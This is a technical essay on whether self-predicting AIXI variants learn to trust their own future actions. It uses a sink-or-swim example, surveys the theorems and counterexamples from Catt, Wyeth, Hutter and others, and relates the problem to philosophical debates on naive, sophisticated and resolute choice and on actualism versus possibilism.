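With a single mixture, an agent's action can be evidence about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent with joint beliefs can conclude that if it cooperates, its copy probably will too. Self-AIXI can't draw this conclusion directly from its choice, because its actions change only its beliefs about its policy.

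However, predicting one's own actions creates a new difficulty. The usual universal mixture contains only computable hypotheses, but an agent that picks the best action according to this mixture is not computable. No hypothesis in the mixture therefore describes the agent correctly, so the theorem that the mixture's predictions become accurate no longer applies. AIXI avoids this problem because it predicts only percepts and takes its own actions as given.

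Wyeth and Hutter showed how severe this problem can be in a variant they call joint AIXI, which uses a joint mixture but plans all its later actions. In one very simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. A person would notice this pattern almost immediately, but for some uncomputable sequences of choices, the joint mixture never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the choice. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also found that a standard adjustment that makes the mixture's probabilities add up to 1 allows it to learn every deterministic computable environment.

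### What a reflective oracle supplies

Self-reflective AIXI solves this problem with a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Usually, an oracle cannot always predict what a program that consults it will do. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it, including programs that ask about themselves.

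Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will produce a given output with probability greater than a threshold $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output A with probability greater than one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs A with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in that case, so its answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

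A program can also use the oracle to calculate a probability to any desired precision. It first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so 20 queries narrow it to a width of about one millionth.

Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. Nobody can build one that gives exact answers, but Leike and colleagues later proved that an algorithm can approximate some reflective oracles with an endless series of improving guesses. An agent that uses such an oracle can be approximated in the same way, but no one has shown this for AIXI itself without allowing a margin of error.

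With a reflective oracle, the agent's own policy becomes one of its hypotheses. The policy is a program that uses the oracle to compare the values of the available actions and takes the best one, choosing at random when they are tied, so it belongs to the class of programs that can consult the oracle. Catt and colleagues had assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was in the class it considers, without giving an example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the class of programs with access to a reflective oracle is such a class.

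The oracle also makes it less important whether an agent uses one mixture or two. Wyeth shows that if all hypotheses can consult the oracle, Self-AIXI's two mixtures together assign every history the same probability as the joint mixture, up to a constant factor. He concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. But a constant factor can decide whether an agent ever tries an action, as the dogmatic prior shows.

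### Why the agent still doesn't jump

The agent can stay on the island even if it gives its true policy some weight. In the example with three policies, the agent is a homebody that stays on the shore but would swim if it found itself in the water. Its credence in this policy starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as it stays. But when it considers jumping, it still sets the homebody aside and is left with its old doubt about whether it is the swimmer or the sinker. The oracle lets the agent learn to predict the actions it takes, but the agent never acts in the water.

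Faulty hardware could supply the missing evidence. Wyeth argues that if corruption gives every action at least some fixed chance of occurring at each step, the values that self-reflective AIXI predicts for its actions become accurate. He admits that this assumption builds in exploration the agent didn't have to choose, since it sometimes takes other actions by accident and can learn from the results.

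Wyeth compares the doubtful swimmer with agents that fear traps. He writes that a "similar type of uncertainty blocking exploration is an obstacle for convergence in AIXI", and in any other Bayesian agent that thinks its environment might contain a trap it can't escape. He finds the swimmer's case "more jarring", because its designers could have made it trust itself by having it plan its later actions. But a robot built that way would keep going back into the radioactive room, and Wyeth suspects that some trade-off like this is unavoidable. Hardened AIXI may partly avoid the trade-off, since it plans ahead and can still learn about corruption. It learns about corruption by treating a fault in itself as a fact about its environment, so it would also stay ashore if it feared that its limbs would fail in the water.

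## Can an agent learn to trust itself?

Several researchers have tried to prove that an agent that predicts its own actions eventually acts as well as one that plans its whole future. They have succeeded only for agents that either plan further and further ahead or occasionally act at random.

### The off-policy condition

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's, with both values measured in the environment mixture $\xi$. Success would not make Self-AIXI optimal in the true environment, because AIXI itself can stop exploring too early. Their proof tracks the gap between the best value in the mixture and the value that the self-model $\zeta$ predicts:

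$$\Delta(h) = V^*_{\xi}(h) - V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)$$

Part of this gap is the amount the agent could gain by choosing its next action well and then behaving as the self-model predicts. Self-AIXI always makes this choice, and the self-model learns to predict it, so this part shrinks to zero. The argument requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, a condition called a grain of truth.

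The rest of the gap comes from later actions and is harder to control. AIXI may prefer an action that Self-AIXI never takes, so the proof needs a limit on the gap after such actions too. Catt and colleagues assume one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Bigr] \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(hae)\bigr], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The averages are over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The left side is the gap one step later if the agent takes whichever action makes that gap largest. The right side is the gap after the action the agent actually takes, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. The gap after an untried action may be at most about 5% larger than the gap after the usual one when $\gamma = 0.95$, and about 1% larger when $\gamma = 0.99$.

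Given this condition, if the next action contributes less than $\beta$ to the gap, the gap at any step is below $\beta$ plus $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ times the largest later gap. Since $\gamma(1+\alpha)$ is less than 1, the gap can't exceed $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, this bound is about $32\beta$, and it goes to zero as the self-model improves.

Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets the condition "sensible off-policy", and Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy". Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues consider the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

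Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI shares AIXI's self-optimising property, but this theorem has a similar weakness. They assume that the value the agent's self-model predicts keeps up with the values of policies that are already close to optimal, and they had not found any interesting classes of policies and environments for which this holds.

### What the condition presupposes

The sink-or-swim example shows how strong the off-policy condition is. Let $\gamma = 0.95$. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Jumping gives 0 for one step, and then the agent gets 1 forever if it swims or 0 forever if it sinks. The best plan from the shore is to jump and then swim, which has value 0.95. The self-model again gives swimming a probability of 0.4 once the agent is in the water.

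After a long time on the shore, the self-model correctly predicts that the agent will stay. The best value there is 0.95 and the self-model predicts 0.5, a gap of 0.45. In the water, the best value is 1 and the self-model predicts 0.4, a gap of 0.6. The condition fails because it requires the gap after a jump to be below 0.45/0.95, or about 0.474.

The condition would hold if the self-model gave swimming a probability above 0.526. But jumping would then have a value above 0.95 × 0.526 ≈ 0.5, so the agent would jump. An agent that stays ashore because it doubts that it would swim therefore cannot meet the condition. Wyeth complains that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion", and in this example it does, because it presupposes that the agent already knows it would swim, although it has never been in the water.

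### Wyeth's self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with an explicit assumption about what the agent believes about itself. He started from an agent that is certain of its environment and its own policy. Such an agent knows it will pick the best available action at every later step, including in the water, so it gives jumping its full value. The same reasoning works at every step of a longer plan, so an agent that chooses one action at a time behaves just like one that plans everything. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had implicitly relied on this when they constructed a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle.

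Wyeth hoped to show that near-certainty is almost as good. Let $\psi$ be the true environment, which he assumes to be deterministic, and let $\pi_S$ be the policy of self-reflective AIXI. Write $\psi^{\pi_S}$ for the probabilities of the histories that this policy produces in $\psi$, and $\rho$ for the agent's joint mixture over actions and percepts. The theorem states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if

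$$\rho \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S},$$

then the value of $\pi_S$ in $\psi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. In other words, an agent that is almost sure of the truth about both its environment and itself acts almost optimally.

This kind of self-trust would have been useful because evidence of corrupted actions could still overturn it. Without such evidence, the trust would tend to last. In a deterministic environment, percepts never count against the true hypothesis, and the agent's own actions count against it only when the agent breaks ties at random. Wyeth calls this a "basin of attraction" for self-trust.

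Wyeth tries to show that self-doubt lowers the agent's value estimate by at most $\delta$ at each step within its effective horizon, beyond which at most $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains. If so, with $\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the agent would underestimate the best value by at most about 0.11. To get this bound, Wyeth replaces the value of $\pi_S$ at each step with the highest of the values of the available actions. This replacement isn't justified, because the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, which may not have the highest true value if its prediction for an untried action is too low.

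Wyeth later added a note to the post saying the theorem is "currently broken" for this reason. He thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair it, but doubts the theorem is true as stated.

### A nearly certain agent that stays ashore

The following derivation, which is not Wyeth's, shows how the theorem can fail for a simple mixture. Suppose the agent knows its environment and assigns credence 0.999 to the homebody from the earlier example, which never jumps but would swim if it did, and 0.001 to the sinker, which jumps half the time and then sinks.

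When the agent considers a jump, Bayes's rule gives

$$w(\text{homebody} \mid \text{jump}) = \frac{0.999 \times 0}{0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 0.5} = 0.$$

The sinker's credence rises to 1, so jumping has value 0 and the agent stays. The homebody therefore describes the agent correctly, and the theorem's condition holds with $\delta = 0.001$. But the agent gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.95. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a billion doesn't change this, because the jump rules out the homebody but not the sinker, however small the sinker's credence was.

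In this example, the true value of jumping and then following the agent's own policy is 0.95, since the agent would in fact swim. The true value of its policy on the shore is only 0.5. The proof is wrong because it takes the policy's value to be the higher of the two.

A different belief would have been just as self-fulfilling. Suppose the agent instead gives credence 0.999 to the hypothesis that it jumps at once and then swims. In this case, considering a jump strengthens that hypothesis, so jumping has a value of almost 0.95. The agent jumps and swims, as it expected. Both agents are nearly certain of the truth about themselves, but only the second acts well. A repaired theorem would need some way to favour the better belief.

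### One step short

A universal prior does not always protect an agent from this problem, even though it includes infinitely many policies and many of those that jump also swim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that for any fixed $k$, there are a computable environment and a universal prior with which a $k$-step planner never converges to the policy that is best according to its own mixture. The result covers Self-AIXI, for which $k$ is 1, and holds even when the agent's hypotheses include the truth about both the environment and its own policy.

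The environment has two actions, up and down, like the one in Lattimore and Hutter's proof, but with different rewards. Up gives a reward of $R$ at every step until the agent first plays down, and nothing after that. Down gives nothing the first $k$ times in a row that the agent plays it, and 1 every time after that. An agent that has only played up so far can keep getting $R$ or switch to down for good. Switching gives no reward for $k$ steps and has value $\gamma^k$, so the agent should switch if $R$ is below $\gamma^k$.

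Now suppose the self-model predicts that the agent will play up whenever it isn't planning its own actions. The agent can plan $k$ downs, but the first reward comes only with the next down, and the self-model predicts up at that step. Up gives no reward, so the plan seems worthless and the agent keeps playing up. If it could plan one more step, it would see the reward.

With the universal prior in the proof, the self-model is only nearly certain that the agent will play up. The proof therefore takes $R$ between $\gamma^{k+1}$ and $\gamma^k$, so that even generous assumptions about what happens after the planned steps can't make down look better. Some examples with $\gamma = 0.95$:

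| Steps planned, $k$ | Reward for up, $R$ | Value of switching to down | Reward per step once down pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.599 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 1 |

The agent loses little discounted value by refusing to switch, at most 0.03 in these cases. But the loss is permanent, and it can be very large in undiscounted reward. The 50-step planner gets 0.075 at every step, while an agent that started with 50 downs would get 1 at every step afterwards.

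### How the prior keeps the agent distrustful

A prior that puts most of its weight on the policy "always play up" is not enough for this proof. That policy assigns probability zero to $k$ downs in a row, so it loses all its weight when the agent considers such a plan, just as the homebody does when the agent considers a jump. The prediction then depends on the remaining policies, so those must be pessimistic too for the proof to work.

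It does so by giving every other program a twin, much as Leike's dogmatic prior gives every environment a double. The twin chooses the same actions as the original until it has played down $k$ times in a row, and after that it always plays up. The reference machine is built to give the twin a shorter program than the original.

Suppose the self-model should predict up with a probability of at least 0.99. The machine's list of programs then starts with nine differently written copies of a program that describes the true environment and the policy of always playing up. Each further place on the list takes one more bit to reach, which halves the weight, so these nine copies have about 99.8% of the total. Every remaining program has a twin at least eight places earlier on the list, with at least 256 times its weight, which predicts that the agent will go back to up after $k$ downs in a row. When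 the agent considers playing those $k$ downs, the nine copies are ruled out because they predict only ups, but the twins outweigh the original programs, so the self-model still predicts up.

The agent has no comparable doubt about its environment. The nine copies describe the environment correctly, and because the environment is deterministic, the weight of the correct description never falls. AIXI with the same environment mixture would play down from the start, but the $k$-step planner plays up forever, and its actions confirm its self-model's predictions.

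A more complicated version of the proof covers agents with a single joint mixture. It uses two kinds of twin, one that forces the environment to behave as intended and one that forces the policy to return to up. The result also holds whether the programs use a reflective oracle, another oracle, or no oracle at all.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents this as a refutation of Catt and colleagues' conjecture. It credits Wyeth with pointing out Self-AIXI's failure at about the same time, though Wyeth gave no rigorous proof. Catt and colleagues had allowed for exceptions in exotic classes of environments, but this counterexample uses an ordinary class containing every computable environment. Only the reference machine is unusual, and the theorem doesn't show how Self-AIXI behaves with a more natural one.

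### Letting the plan grow

The counterexample works only if the environment's designer knows $k$. An agent that plans further ahead as it ages would eventually plan beyond any fixed number of unrewarded downs.

Discounting explains why this should help in general. Rewards after the first $k$ steps carry $\gamma^k$ of the total weight, so false predictions about later actions can lower the value of a plan by at most $\gamma^k$. The agent may lose that much at every step, which adds up to at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted value. With $\gamma = 0.95$, planning 117 steps ahead keeps the loss, as measured by the agent's own mixture, below 0.05. The loss goes to zero as $k$ grows.

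*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a result of this kind for any number of interacting agents. At time $t$, each agent plans $k_t$ steps ahead and may choose an action whose predicted value is up to $\varepsilon_t$ below the best. The proof allows this margin because computing exact values could take infinitely many queries to its oracle. With the margin, an agent needs only a limited number of queries, so its own policy is among the hypotheses. If $k_t$ grows without limit and $\varepsilon_t$ goes to zero, the agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof doesn't need the off-policy condition.

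In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. Because the hypotheses include the truth, each agent learns to predict what it will see. But its beliefs about actions that nobody takes can be wrong.

Suppose two traders each get a reward of 0.5 per step at home and would each get 1 if both went to the market. Each is convinced that the other would attack anyone who came to the market, though neither actually would. Both stay at home, and each correctly predicts that the other will too. Staying is the best response to their beliefs, so this is a subjective equilibrium. Longer plans remove an agent's doubt about its own actions but not about how the world would respond.

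Long plans also require the kind of large search that self-prediction was meant to avoid. With two actions and two percepts, there are about $10^{70}$ possible histories of the next 117 steps. An agent that plans that far also assumes that it will control its next 117 actions, the same assumption that sends the cleaning robot back into the radioactive room.

### Acting at random

*A Model-Free Universal AI* keeps Self-AIXI's one-step choice and adds random actions. With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, and with probability $\tau$ it picks at random from all available actions. The paper proves that, if the hypotheses include the true environment and the agent's own policy, the agent's shortfall in the true environment eventually stays within a margin that depends on $\tau$. Catt and colleagues sought a weaker result, which was only to match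 AIXI's performance. But an agent that drowns because of a random action still counts as optimal afterwards, just as an agent in hell does.

Like the proof by Catt and colleagues, this proof splits the agent's shortfall into a part due to the next action and a part due to later ones. It then follows the later part for $L$ steps along the path where the agent's own policy falls furthest behind the best one. The remainder after those steps contributes at most $\gamma^L$. Catt and colleagues had to assume that the gap on such a path stays close to the gap on the agent's usual path. This proof only requires the agent's predictions to be accurate along the path, and it uses the random actions to show that they are.

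The agent's predictions become accurate for the futures its own policy makes likely. Let $\beta$ be the largest remaining difference between the probability that the agent gives to any future event and the true probability. Averaged over the paths the agent might really take, the errors in its action values are then at most $2\beta$. If there are $|A|$ actions, the agent takes each of them with probability at least $\tau/|A|$ at every step. It therefore follows any particular sequence of $n$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|A|)^n$, so a large error on that path would show up in the average. The errors along the path are at most

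$$2\beta\left(\frac{|A|}{\tau}\right)^{n}.$$

If $\tau$ were zero, the agent might never take the path, and this limit would be infinite. With any positive $\tau$ and a fixed $n$, the limit goes to zero as the agent learns and $\beta$ shrinks.

The limit can be very loose. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, each further action multiplies it by 200, so for a jump followed by 14 strokes it is about $10^{35}$ times $\beta$. The proof gives no estimate of how long the agent takes to make $\beta$ small enough. The random actions also cause a permanent loss of at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this maximum is 0.04 if $\tau$ is 0.001 and 0.4 if $\tau$ is 0.01.

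The agent can do much better in sink or swim than these limits suggest. With $\tau = 0.01$, an agent that prefers to stay still jumps with probability 0.005 at each step. The homebody in its self-model does too, so considering a jump no longer rules out the homebody. If the agent starts with credence 0.999 that it is the homebody, a jump would still leave odds of about ten to one that it is. The homebody would almost certainly swim, so the agent deliberately jumps at the first opportunity.

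Even an agent that starts with equal credence in the two policies soon comes to trust itself. At first, a jump would make the sinker a hundred times more likely than the homebody. But the homebody stays ashore with probability 0.995 at each step and the sinker with probability 0.5, so each step ashore nearly doubles the odds that the agent is the homebody. After eight steps, those odds would be about 2.5 to 1 even if the agent jumped. Jumping then has a value of about 0.67, more than staying, so the agent jumps. Its trust comes mostly from watching itself stay ashore, though staying ashore taught it nothing about swimming when its policy gave jumping a probability of zero.

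Both agents in Catt and colleagues' experiments also took random actions, with a probability that started at 0.2 and fell by 0.1% per step. This comes to about 200 random actions in a run of 10,000 steps. The good results of Self-AIXI's approximation are therefore no evidence that a self-predicting agent would come to trust itself without random actions.

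## Is doubt about oneself the same obstacle as doubt about the world?

The agent that doubts it would swim and the agent that fears a trap both need a credence above 0.5 before they will act, and neither gets the evidence that could raise it. Wyeth calls the two kinds of uncertainty similar. The calculation is the same for a single decision, but the two kinds of doubt differ in what can remove them and in whether the agent is better off without them.

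### Counting later actions as part of the environment

Wyeth and Hutter define an operation that combines a policy and an environment into one probability distribution over histories. If we apply it to the self-model $\zeta$ and the environment mixture $\xi$, the probability of what follows action $a_t$ is

$$\xi(e_t \mid h a_t)\;\zeta(a_{t+1} \mid h a_t e_t)\;\xi(e_{t+1} \mid h a_t e_t a_{t+1})\cdots$$

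A self-predicting agent values $a_t$ by averaging its reward over these futures. It would calculate the same value if it believed that a machine would take over after this action and choose all its later actions with the probabilities in $\zeta$. Such a machine would be part of the environment, so "I would sink" amounts to a belief that the machine will drown the agent whatever the agent wants, which is a trap.

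The same thresholds apply. If staying ashore had value 0.9, the agent would have to be more than 90% sure it could swim before entering the water. If a rope automatically pulled a sinking agent back to shore, so that it lost only one step's reward, a probability of about 0.048 would be enough with $\gamma = 0.95$. The agent also lacks evidence for the same reason. While it stays ashore, its actions are equally likely whether it would sink or swim.

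The translation works for one decision at a time. The imaginary machine chooses the strokes only in the calculation the agent makes on the shore. If the agent ended up in the water, it would choose its own strokes, whereas a real trap remains a trap after the agent enters it.

Extending the translation to the agent's present action leads to doubt about whether that action has any effect. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a LessWrong post, describes an approximation of AIXI that runs on a physical computer and has worked out the laws of physics. Because those laws govern the computer, they also predict the agent's outputs. A model that ignores the agent's choices therefore predicts as well as one in which the choices control the output wire, and by the post's estimate it is about 10,000 bits simpler. An agent that believed this model would think that nothing it did mattered.

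A commenter replied that such a model gives every action the same value, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. The post had already answered that arbitrary models would then determine the choice, such as one in which a particular string of output bits brings a large reward. Another commenter responded that equally simple models attach a penalty to the same string. The swimmer's doubt doesn't cancel out, because only one of the two actions now available to it leads into the water.

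### Where the parallel fails

Planning ahead removes self-doubt but not the fear of a trap. Wyeth and Hutter define a second operation, which recovers an environment from a distribution over histories by treating the actions as given. It returns $\xi$ when applied to the combination of $\zeta$ and $\xi$, which removes the self-model. An agent that plans all its later actions uses only $\xi$, so its beliefs about what it will do later can't affect its choice. Its belief that there may be a trap is part of $\xi$, so that belief remains however far ahead the agent plans.

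An agent's beliefs about itself can also affect whether they are true. Whether a trap exists doesn't depend on what the agent believes, but what the agent would do in the water depends partly on its self-model. In the simple case, the agent would swim if it jumped, and it keeps its false doubt only because acting on that doubt stops it from jumping.

With a slightly longer crossing, the agent's doubt about itself can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the agent lands beside a buoy and can cling to it for a reward of 0.3 at every step. To cross, it must take one stroke away from the buoy and then a second, and it drowns if it doesn't take the second. If its self-model gives the second stroke a probability of 0.2, leaving the buoy has value 0.2, so it clings to the buoy and never crosses. In the same water, an agent whose self-model gives a probability of 0.9 leaves the buoy and then takes the second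 stroke, because swimming is better than drowning.

An agent might also learn about itself without jumping into the water. Wyeth asks what would happen if a self-predicting agent read its own source code, and supposes that it would become certain of its future decisions. If the program always takes the best action, anyone who reads it can work out that the agent would swim after jumping in. But a universal mixture also contains hypotheses in which the code correctly predicts the agent's actions only until it jumps, so reading the code may not convince the agent that it would swim. Wyeth leaves the question open.

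Finally, self-doubt is sometimes correct. Suppose the swimmer may have a fault that would paralyse it in the water six times out of ten, and that it would certainly swim otherwise. If its credence in the fault is $c$, jumping has value

$$c \times 0.4 + (1-c) \times 1 = 1 - 0.6c,$$

so it should jump if $c$ is below 5/6. An agent that always trusts itself jumps even when it has overwhelming evidence of the fault, like the cleaning robot that keeps going back into the radioactive room. What the swimmer needs is to drop its doubts about its choices and keep its doubts about its limbs. Hardened AIXI tries to do this by treating only the faults as part of the environment.

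### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists have long disagreed about how an agent should take its own later choices into account. Their standard example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail home. If he passes the Sirens' island unrestrained, the song will make him want to stay forever. If his crew ties him to the mast, he will get home, but somewhat humiliated.

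The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* compares three approaches. A naive chooser assumes that it can follow any path and sets out on the best one, so a naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want at each later point and picks the best path among those it would actually follow. In the encyclopedia's table for this approach, Ulysses's later choice is a state of the world, and staying with the Sirens has probability 1. The swimmer's strokes were treated as part of the environment in the same way. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it.

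The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, discusses its forerunners in *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He finds the contrast between naive and sophisticated choice in an article by the economist Robert Strotz. Much of the article is about people who overvalue consumption in the near future, and who may plan to save next month but then spend the money when the time comes.

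The three approaches give the swimmer different advice only if something would go wrong in the water:

| Chooser | If it would want to swim on | If it would be tempted to give up | If its limbs would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Jumps and crosses | Jumps and drowns | Jumps and drowns |
| Sophisticated, with a correct forecast | Jumps and crosses | Stays | Stays |
| Resolute | Jumps and crosses | Jumps and keeps to its plan | Stays |

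The swimmer belongs in the first column. Its preferences don't change, since it prefers swimming to sinking both before and after the jump. A sophisticated chooser that predicts its later choices from its preferences therefore expects to swim, so it jumps. It refuses to jump only if it predicts its actions in some other way, for example with a self-model built without evidence of how it behaves in the water.

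The economist Peter Hammond showed that only a fully Bayesian agent can always count on following the plan that looked best at the start. The swimmer's preferences meet that standard, so its problem is a bad forecast rather than a conflict with its later self. Like a naive chooser, AIXI assumes it can carry out any plan. With geometric discounting, this assumption is harmless as long as AIXI actually controls its actions.

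The naive chooser pursues plans it could have predicted would fail. The sophisticated chooser avoids this but depends on its forecast, and it can lose the whole crossing if that forecast is wrong. The encyclopedia's objection to resolute choice is that acting against one's preferences for the sake of an earlier plan seems to make no sense, because anyone who values keeping to a plan should already count that among their preferences.

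Defenders of resolute choice reply that the agent should judge its way of deliberating as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains the dispute with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would be paid before the afternoon, so by then you would have no reason to drink it. If you foresee this, you can't form the intention. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that a rational person would drink, because people who carry out such plans end up richer, but many philosophers find this conclusion absurd.

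The swimmer doesn't need such a strong principle, since it will also want to finish the crossing later. But resolve could still improve its forecast of what it will do. If it has usually carried out its plans, a plan to swim is evidence that it will swim.

*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment on people whose preferences were inconsistent over time. Very few behaved like sophisticated choosers. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute.

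### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers ask whether an agent's obligations depend on what it would later do, or only on what it could do. Holly Smith introduced the standard case in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives this version. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write it, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but she wouldn't write it if she agreed to.

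Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would have the better result. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended a form of actualism in 1986, in which an option's value is the value of what would in fact happen if the agent took it.

Possibilists and actualists would both tell the swimmer to jump, possibilists because it could swim and actualists because it would. They disagree only about an agent that would freely choose to sink. But the swimmer doesn't know what it would do. Actualists who go by the agent's own credences instead of the facts must tell a swimmer to stay if it gives swimming a probability of 0.4.

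This change also weakens one of Jackson and Pargetter's arguments. Their theory implies that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that she ought to agree and write the review, and she can't do both. They reply that she can still avoid doing wrong, because if she did agree and write the review, it would be false that she wouldn't write it, so she would have had no obligation to decline. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, Etc., objects that this reply fails if her later failure is only very likely. Even if she does write the review, she was unlikely to, so she still ought to have declined.

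A swimmer that ignores its doubts and crosses safely also made the wrong choice, judged by its credences on the shore. According to the post, people have reasons for single acts but not for sequences of acts, because nobody can perform a whole sequence at once. On this view, an agent on the shore can't choose "jump and then swim", although it would be good if that happened.

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), another post on the same blog, emphasises that Jackson and Pargetter separate how to value options from which options to compare. An agent that expects to sink should stay if the options are jumping and staying, but should jump and swim if the options are complete plans. Self-AIXI compares single actions and AIXI compares complete plans, so both verdicts can be correct answers to different questions. But the agent on the shore still has to either jump or stay,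 and critics complain that the theory doesn't specify which answer the agent should act on.

The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome, as when Procrastinate agrees and the student gets nothing. The philosopher Christopher Woodard's example, like the swimmer's, involves only self-interest. Smith would benefit from a flight but is afraid of flying and wouldn't board if she bought a ticket, so it seems foolish to tell her to buy one. Possibilists answer that she ought to buy the ticket and fly, but if she isn't going to fly, she ought not to buy it.

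Unlike AIXI, possibilism doesn't send the cleaning robot into the radioactive room, because possibilism requires only what an agent can do, and the robot can't prevent its own malfunctions.

Critics of actualism usually object that it excuses people too easily, since Procrastinate escapes an obligation merely by being unreliable. Self-doubt similarly excuses the swimmer from crossing. Actualists reply that ignoring how people would really behave can do great harm.

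Smith (then publishing as Holly Goldman) later proposed a test that separates the cases better. An agent has the relevant ability to do something later only if it would do it if it now wanted to. The swimmer passes because wanting to cross would be enough to make it swim, while Procrastinate and the robot fail. But the swimmer can't apply the test to itself unless it already knows how it would behave in the water.

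### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues for this with a bet. Suppose the agent is in the water and prefers swimming to sinking. Someone offers it a ticket that pays 0.1 if it swims. It can buy the ticket and then swim, so buying is worthwhile at any price below 0.1. If the price an agent would pay reveals its credence, its credence in swimming must be 1. But then it regards sinking as impossible, swimming is its only option, and it has nothing to decide.

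In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) rejects the argument because an agent with any doubt about whether it will swim would be unwise to pay the full 0.1, when it could at best break even. Levi answers that an agent with such doubts doesn't regard the action as under its control, so it isn't deliberating about it. He accepts that people can predict actions they don't control.

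Levi's view therefore allows the swimmer to predict its strokes while it is on the shore and can't yet choose them. Once in the water, it should stop predicting and choose. Levi also denies that choosing step by step is equivalent to choosing a complete plan at the start, so he wouldn't count "jump and then swim" as an option on the shore. Wyeth remarks that "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction," and AIXI goes further than Levi because it also chooses its later actions in advance.

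The ban on predicting one's present choice would affect the agent that thought it might be a homebody, a swimmer or a sinker. Its credences in those policies imply a probability of 0.25 that it will jump now, and it used this probability to lower its credence in swimming from 0.7 to 0.4. Without that probability, the agent would keep the 0.7 and jump. But the ban doesn't guarantee that an agent will jump, because Levi allows probabilities for what would follow each option, and an agent could start with a credence of 0.4 that it would swim if it jumped.

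In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rebuts many of the arguments for the ban and suggests several uses for credences about one's own options. In a reply, Vavova describes the disputed thesis more broadly, as the claim that a deliberating agent shouldn't consider evidence about what it is likely to do. That thesis would rule out the swimmer's inference even if the agent were entitled to those credences.

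*Decision and Prediction* (Hieronymi, 2026) considers cases in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. People normally base predictions on evidence and decisions on reasons for acting, but in these cases the prediction and the decision agree. The swimmer would have an excellent reason to swim, and it usually acts on such reasons. Its self-model could include this as evidence that it will swim, but a self-model based only on which policies fit the agent's past actions may leave it out.

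### Refusing free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never has reason to refuse free information relevant to its decision. At worst, it can ignore what it learns. The proof assumes that the agent will use the information as it now thinks best, and an agent that distrusts its later self can't assume that.

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) study a person whose preferences are inconsistent over time and who decides how much to consume of something that may harm them later. They show that this person, who can't bind their later selves, may stop learning about the harm before knowing the truth, even though learning is free.

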